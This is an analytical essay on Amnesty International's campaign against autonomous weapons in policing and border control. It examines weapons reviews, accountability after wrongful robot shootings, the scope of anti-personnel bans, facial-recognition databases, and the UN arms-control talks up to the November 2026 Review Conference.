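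Better reviews of this kind would still not cover policing. Article 36 covers weapons of warfare, and the law sometimes treats the same weapon differently in war and in policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it in suitable types and quantities. Dum-dum bullets, which expand on impact, are unlawful in war but sometimes lawful for police. Whether an army may use a weapon therefore does not determine whether police may use it. Article 36's phrase "any other rule of international law" includes human rights law, but Amnesty understood the phrase to cover only military operations in armed conflict.

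For police weapons, Amnesty cited Principle 3 of the Basic Principles, under which states should carefully evaluate "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to reduce the danger to uninvolved people. Amnesty acknowledged that this covers only less-lethal weapons. Principle 3 also addresses the danger to bystanders, not to the person police are aiming at, and does not require an independent evaluator. The rest of the sentence, which Amnesty did not quote, says that the use of such weapons should be carefully controlled. That would have helped Amnesty's case, but it does not specify human control.

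A police robot with a gun falls outside both Article 36, which covers only weapons of war, and Principle 3, which covers only non-lethal weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee later narrowed this gap with General Comment 36, which puts the burden of proof for autonomous weapons on states and makes no exception for police weapons, but the Committee did not appoint anyone to check compliance.

Government practice suggests that this matters for ordinary police weapons too. When Crowley asked Australia about FireStorm, which an Australian company had bought, officials said the export control office had not formally reviewed the launcher's legality under human rights law or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Spain told him that RiotBot was lawful to make and that officials assessed each application for an export licence. An export licence at best protects people abroad, and does not show whether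 Spanish police could lawfully use the robot.

If states would not agree to a ban, Amnesty International wanted an independent expert body, with a basis in law, to test any AWS before police used it. The state would have to identify a need that weapons under human control could not meet, then show that each specific use of each type of weapon could be fully lawful. Supervisors would have to keep checking the weapon's effects after it was introduced.

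Amnesty did not say how reliable a robot would have to be. To be 95 per cent confident that it would fire wrongly in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 staged encounters without an error, and the result would apply only to encounters like the staged ones. They might have to start again after a substantial software update. Such testing would be expensive, but not obviously impossible.

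The larger problem is that no AWS could pass the independent review Amnesty proposed. Amnesty defined an AWS as a weapon without enough human control to ensure lawful use, and it described meaningful human control as necessary for supervising any device properly. It also said that the ethical and accountability objections would remain even if a machine met every technical challenge. The review can therefore help decide whether a particular police robot has enough human control, but it is hardly a compromise with governments that want to use robots without that control.

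The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) clarifies some of what Principle 3 leaves vague. It sets out general principles on force, then covers particular weapons and scenarios, with an emphasis on protests. An investigator can use it to judge whether police misused a weapon, and a reviewer could draw test cases from it. It does not bind states as a treaty would, and because it deals with less-lethal weapons, it does not fill the gap for robots armed with guns.

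### After a wrongful shooting

Suppose the robot facing the man with the knife shoots him dead just after he drops it. Principle 22 requires an effective review process, independent authorities that can take up the case, and a prompt, detailed report to them. Amnesty International interprets the Basic Principles as extending responsibility beyond the individual officer to those who ordered or supervised the operation, and to the whole agency. It argues that with an AWS, an investigator could examine everyone involved and find nobody to punish.

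A court cannot punish the robot. Amnesty says that neither the programmer nor the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen how it would react in any given circumstance, because it might face countless situations. The programmer may have finished work years earlier, and the manufacturer may have delivered exactly what the police ordered. The officer who deployed the robot did not choose to fire. Without effective human oversight of the robot, the officer's commander could not have prevented the shot and cannot usefully reprimand the robot afterwards. Principle 24 makes superiors responsible when they knew or should have known that officers under them were using unlawful force and failed to act, but the robot is not an officer and may not have used unlawful force before.

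The victim's family also has a right to a remedy. States must provide reparation for violations, including compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees that the violation will not happen again. Amnesty adopted Human Rights Watch's argument that an accountability gap would defeat this right, and concluded that AWS without effective human control would make accountability "impossible".

The family's claim need not depend on finding a guilty individual, so that conclusion is too strong. The Covenant places the duty not to kill arbitrarily on the state. Although the government might call the shooting an unforeseeable malfunction, it chose to arm a machine whose behaviour it could not foresee. It would also have to investigate, since Amnesty quotes Heyns's statement that failing to investigate such a death is a separate violation of the right to life. At the CCW meeting, Norway insisted on both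 individual and state responsibility. According to Wareham, Israel argued that people who develop and use these weapons are responsible for ensuring that they operate lawfully in war. A government could say the same about policing.

Negligence law weakens the argument further. Liability generally depends on whether someone took reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm, and doesn't require that person to have predicted the exact event. A manufacturer that never tested its robot on people who were surrendering could be negligent even if nobody could have predicted this shooting. So could a commander who kept the robot in service after an earlier mistake. Some national laws protect police or their contractors from lawsuits, but those protections can also defeat claims over shootings by human officers.

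Compensation still leaves a narrower gap, because it does not punish anyone and a rich police force might treat it as a running cost. If everyone took reasonable care and the robot still shot a man who had surrendered, a criminal court might have nobody it could fairly convict. A government could make one named officer criminally liable for whatever the robot did, but that would punish her for a decision she did not make and could not stop. This is a good reason to require human control over each use of force, but it does not show that victims could never obtain a remedy without such control.

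### The drone strikes in Pakistan

Amnesty used its 2013 investigation of American drone strikes in Pakistan to show how distance from a killing weakens accountability. It had documented killings that might have been unlawful and called for independent investigations. Amnesty said that none had taken place by April 2015. The United States had kept the strikes secret and refused to explain the legal basis for individual attacks, and travel restrictions made the affected areas hard to reach.

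But people controlled those drones, authorised each strike and fired the weapons, so investigators would have had individuals to question. A government's refusal to investigate stopped them, and it could have refused just as easily after a strike by a piloted aircraft. Amnesty blamed the lack of accountability partly on the operators' distance from the decision to strike, and argued that autonomy would increase that distance. To support this argument, it would have needed to compare drone strikes with similar killings by soldiers on the ground, but it did not.

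The example also fits poorly in a paper about policing. A shooting in a city street leaves a body and witnesses, and a local prosecutor usually has access to the scene. A foreign government cannot easily keep any of this from the public. Autonomy could still make matters worse by giving officials another excuse, although a robot's records might make the facts easier to establish if investigators could obtain them. The Pakistani case is better evidence that human control does not guarantee accountability than that autonomy destroys it. A treaty that required human control but not investigations would not solve this problem.

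### What Amnesty asked for in 2015

Amnesty's main demand was a pre-emptive ban on the development, transfer, deployment and use of AWS. Failing that, it wanted states to adopt Heyns's moratorium. The recommendations covered both lethal and less-lethal weapons and dropped the 2014 condition that a less-lethal weapon's injuries "could easily be fatal", which brought the demand closer to Amnesty's reasoning. The paper's introduction, however, described the less-lethal part of the ban as covering systems that could cause death or serious injury.

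Amnesty International also proposed an informal working group on human rights within the CCW, even though it objected that the CCW does not cover policing. CCW delegates were already debating what "autonomous" and "meaningful human control" meant, and Amnesty wanted human rights specialists to work alongside them. For the same reason, it asked governments to include human rights experts in their delegations. It did not want the CCW to be the only forum for the subject, and supported Heyns's April 2014 request for the Human Rights Council to remain involved.

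Few governments supported the main demand, a ban. By Wareham's account, Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their support for one at the April meeting, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine backed one for the first time. No state said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them. At least a dozen states supported a more modest step, creating a formal Group of Governmental Experts to continue the talks.

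## From a total ban to a two-part treaty: 2016 to November 2026

### Armed police and border robots

In spring 2018, Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters near the Gaza fence. That August, Amnesty International (2018) called the drones "semi-autonomous" when it complained that governments had largely overlooked the likely use of autonomous weapons by police. The label overstated the drones' autonomy, because people flew them and released the gas, though software may have kept them steady.

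People also decided when to fire in the other well-documented cases. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in Hebron and at the al-Aroub refugee camp, in the occupied West Bank, where soldiers do much of the policing. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track a target, but a soldier decides whether to shoot. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana used operator-controlled drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi.

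Two American plans for armed robots with human operators were halted in 2022 before they were put into use. In June, Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced a drone with an electric-shock weapon as an answer to school shootings. It paused the project within days, after most of its ethics board resigned. In November, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill with robots carrying explosives, as Dallas police had done in 2016, but reversed the decision a week later.

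None of these machines attacked a person without a human decision, so they do not yet confirm Amnesty's 2015 prediction about police robots. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, however, that campaigners believe armed forces have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. This matters for policing if, as Amnesty expects, police later acquire weapons that armies have used.

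Amnesty brought borders into its campaign in November 2021 with "Escape the Scan", an augmented-reality filter for Instagram and Facebook that mimicked a weapon's facial recognition and movement sensors. A large version ran for two weeks at a shopping centre in east London. *Killer robots*, Amnesty International UK's press release for the filter, described a possible future of "war, policing and border control", but its examples of hardware were military, such as a Russian robot tank and small Chinese drones that could attack anything giving off body heat. Amnesty's later work on borders, including *The Digital Border* (2024), dealt mainly with surveillance and data.

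The case for covering borders therefore relies more on law than on examples of known machines. Border guards who exercise police powers must follow the same rules on the use of force as police. A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a border would not distinguish people who threaten someone's life from people who have only crossed illegally, for example by climbing a fence at night.

### A new definition and four demands

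In 2018 Amnesty still wanted a total ban on fully autonomous weapons. It also wanted binding standards to keep humans at the centre of a weapon's "critical functions", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets. By April 2024 it had changed both its definition and its main demand.

In a resolution of December 2023, the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. This brief was wider than the CCW's, and Amnesty International used it to submit a paper on law enforcement. The paper defines an AWS as a weapon that finds a target and uses force on it in response to its sensors, without a person ordering that attack at the time.

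Under the 2015 definition, no AWS could be lawful. The new definition describes how a weapon works and leaves open whether it is lawful. It also covers devices too simple to be called intelligent. A tear-gas mine that goes off when someone lifts it now counts as an AWS, because it has a crude sensor and acts without a human command.

A definition this broad makes a total ban hard to defend. It would take in a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, for example. Amnesty instead proposed a treaty with four parts:

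- a ban on developing, producing, using or trading systems that by their nature people cannot use with meaningful human control;
- a ban on anti-personnel AWS, which are systems "designed to be triggered by the presence of humans" or that use human characteristics as target profiles;
- regulation of all other AWS;
- a positive duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulations a two-tier approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, had recommended a similar one in 2021. The ban on anti-personnel systems also began as a proposal about war. Article 36, the organisation that coined "meaningful human control", argued for the ban in *Targeting people* (2019), which covered only armed conflict because the CCW's mandate did. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon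 Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cited the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent, since a mine is also a sensor-based weapon that people set off.

Amnesty's 2024 submission cited two paragraphs of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 but left out paragraph 65, which would have helped its case. In that paragraph, the Committee said that someone must first establish that autonomous weapons conform with the right to life, "either in times of war or in times of peace". This is not a ban, but Amnesty could have cited it to show governments that treat the subject as purely military that a UN body thinks the problem extends to peacetime.

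### Would the second ban keep AWS out of policing?

A ban on anti-personnel AWS would still let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks, aircraft and missiles, but it would leave police very few uses for them. Amnesty International reasoned that police use lethal and less-lethal weapons "almost exclusively" on people, so a ban on systems that profile, target and apply force to people would rule out AWS in law enforcement.

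This argument is neat because it depends only on what triggers the weapon, so nobody has to prove that machines judge badly. But it relies on the word "almost", because some police systems target objects. Suppose a prison installs a device that detects drones carrying drugs or phones and fires a net at them. A drone triggers it, so the second ban does not apply. If staff can limit where and when it operates, and can switch it off, the first ban does not apply either, and the device falls under regulation. That seems right, since the main danger is that a drone will fall on someone, and rules about where the system may fire could deal with that.

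Vehicles are a harder case. A border post might have a gun that fires automatically at any car that drives through the barrier without stopping. The car triggers the gun, but the bullets may kill the driver, who may have panicked or had her brakes fail. Under the UN Basic Principles this is force against a person, but under Amnesty's wording the manufacturer could say that the gun is designed to be triggered by cars and uses no human characteristics. The same defence might work for a weapon that homes in on a mobile phone, or one that attacks small boats.

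The 1997 landmine treaty has this weakness too. It bans mines designed to be set off by a person but not those designed to be set off by a vehicle, even though these kill the people inside. Amnesty's other demands might still cover the border gun, since an officer who is not there when the car arrives hardly controls that particular shot. The AWS treaty would be safer if it banned any AWS whose foreseeable effect is to apply force to people, whatever object triggers it.

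Amnesty also opposed AWS in policing because of its claims about human judgement, accountability and dignity. Those claims do not depend on the inference, but they are more open to dispute. The second ban would have let negotiators avoid settling them.

### Databases of faces

Amnesty also warned about the biometric data that police already hold. Many forces have large databases that link faces and other physical characteristics to criminal records. Amnesty thought it would be "a short step" to feed this data into an AWS that looks for suspects. It also cited a UN special rapporteur's finding that facial recognition can lead to profiling by ethnicity, race, national origin or gender.

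In 2023, Amnesty documented Israel's use of facial recognition on Palestinians, including in Hebron, where the army had installed a remote-controlled turret the year before. Connecting two such systems would be familiar engineering work and may well be a short technical step, though Amnesty did not show that anyone had done it.

The 2021 campaign had concentrated on errors, such as recognition systems failing on women, people of colour and people with disabilities. Better software could reduce those errors but would not remove the discrimination, because a database reflects whom police have stopped and arrested. If police arrested one group more often for the same conduct, a weapon that recognised every face perfectly would still target that group more often.

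Amnesty could also have pressed a simpler legal objection harder. A weapon that attacked people because their faces matched a list would break the rules on force even if every match were correct. A face match identifies a person but doesn't show whether they are threatening anyone at that moment, and being wanted for a crime is not a ground for shooting someone.

### Ban or regulate?

When Amnesty was calling for a complete ban, Lucas Bento, an arbitration lawyer in New York, argued for "smart regulation" instead. *Amnesty International Wants the UN To Ban Killer Robots* (2015) reports that he called a ban politically unworkable and likely to block future peacekeeping technologies.

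The 2024 proposal concedes part of this, since it would regulate AWS aimed at objects. Bento's second point still has some force for AWS aimed at people, because a ban written now would also prohibit a machine that turned out, decades later, to hurt fewer people than officers do. Regulators could instead allow narrow uses and widen them as evidence came in.

It is hard, though, to find a narrow police use that would be lawful. The best candidate may be a fixed perimeter, such as the inner fence of a nuclear store, with loud warnings and less-lethal weapons. Even there, an intruder might be a protester, a confused patient or a child. A guard watching through a camera could try milder means first, as the law requires. A regulation strict enough to enforce this rule would require the guard to approve the shot, so the system would no longer be autonomous in the relevant sense. For most police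 uses, strict regulation and a ban would therefore have nearly the same effect. Compliance with a ban is easier to check, because a buyer can establish what triggers a weapon more easily than whether it makes good decisions.

Regulation has so far been no more politically workable than a ban. The states that blocked a ban in the CCW also blocked binding rules of any kind.

### How policing dropped out of the talks

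States failed to agree on new rules at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed opposition, particularly from Russia and the United States.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where states decide by vote instead of consensus. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* describes this as a parallel way to get round the objectors. In May 2025, two weeks after Human Rights Watch published *A Hazard to Human Rights*, the Assembly held two days of informal consultations in New York. States could discuss human rights law there as well as the law of war, which made it the most suitable UN meeting yet for Amnesty's argument about the police, but the meeting had no power to negotiate.

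That November, 156 states voted for a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. It called on CCW states to complete a "set of elements for an instrument", with a view to future negotiation (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The vote showed wide support for new rules, but the resolution sent the work back to the CCW in Geneva, the forum least able to cover policing.

The expert group in Geneva was working from a draft that its chair circulated in December 2025. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states that supported negotiating on that basis grew from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week of the next session. Amnesty would welcome some of the draft's provisions, including references to preventing bias and requirements that weapons be predictable and that people be able to trace and explain what the weapons do. But the draft lacked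 the two things that mattered most for policing, and Human Rights Watch (2026) called for both at the group's last session. It said that the bans should also cover systems that target people and that the text should refer to human rights law.

Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft and said these changes could wait for negotiations. This was a reasonable risk, because reopening the text might have meant losing it. A reference to human rights law would not have been enough to cover the police anyway, because it would only have restated duties that armies already have. To cover the police, the treaty needs a clause that extends it beyond armed conflict.

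The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress states had made. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, asks in its subtitle whether the adoption was "Consensus Without Agreement".

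In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol during 2027. Their proposal named no specific bans (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*), so even the keenest governments had not formally requested an anti-personnel ban. On 29 October the disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to advance to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

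### Why some governments object

The United States and Russia have said they prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. A State Department spokesman, asked about the proposed mandate in October 2026, told Løvold that the department does not comment on ongoing negotiations. Both governments had given their reasons in earlier CCW papers. The United States argued in 2018 that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and that states should not stigmatise it. Russia argued in 2019 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that machines could avoid some human errors.

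Neither argument was about policing, and neither applies easily to it. An accurate weapon helps an army that is already entitled to attack its target, but police must first establish that they need to use force at all. A government that relied on Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient would have to accept the existing law on policing as it stands, including the Covenant and the rules on force.

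The best reason for keeping human rights law out of a CCW text is that the CCW is a humanitarian law treaty, its delegations come largely from foreign and defence ministries, and the UN has other bodies for policing. This argument is less convincing because none of those bodies is negotiating a treaty on police AWS.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Policing had become a secondary theme even in publicity from the main groups campaigning on it. Days before the Seventh Review Conference opened, a programme director at Amnesty warned that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and called for meaningful constraints now. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), which carried the statement, said the rights groups' joint appeal concerned the use of killer robots "in battle". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to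 Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) likewise warned of the danger to civilians from military technologies.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority of the CCW's 128 members in favour of binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records the successive drafts, which show what happened to the majority's proposal.

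| Stage | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing humanitarian law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
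| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had not instructed him to agree to negotiations. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reported that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, and that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with no agreement. Experts are to report back in 2028. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but only if no state objects.

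### What the result means for police

The decision places the future instrument under international humanitarian law. Unless states give it a wider scope, as Mexico has said the CCW allows, it will not govern a police force facing a riot or a guard at a peacetime border. The decision also does not guarantee an anti-personnel ban, which was already absent from the experts' draft before the conference began. Amnesty's shortcut needs both an anti-personnel ban and a scope that includes policing. A ban limited to war would leave the police free to use the weapons, while an instrument that covered the police but only regulated AWS would reopen the arguments about whether machines can judge necessity.

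The outcome gives police no new permission either. The Covenant still forbids arbitrary killing, and states still have to meet the Human Rights Committee's condition before they put an autonomous weapon into operation. But there is no specific rule that a buyer, an exporter or a court could apply without first deciding how those general duties apply to a machine.

The ban on anti-personnel systems still has supporters. Less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which argued for returning to the ban. Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people would now have to work outside the CCW.

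A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could cover the police with simple wording. When the CCW produced only partial limits on landmines in the 1990s, willing states negotiated a separate treaty, whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. That promise applies in peacetime and to every agency of the state. States could also use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

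But leaving the CCW would not guarantee a treaty that covers police. The Chemical Weapons Convention also binds its members "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and then exempts law enforcement, including police use of tear gas. Governments could ask for a similar exemption for less-lethal AWS. The 163 votes of October 2026 are not a measure of how many would refuse it, because that resolution was about negotiating within the CCW. The United States, Russia and Israel would also probably stay out of a treaty made outside the CCW, as they have with the landmine ban, so it would not bind their police. A ban on trade could still make the weapons harder to buy for police in member countries.
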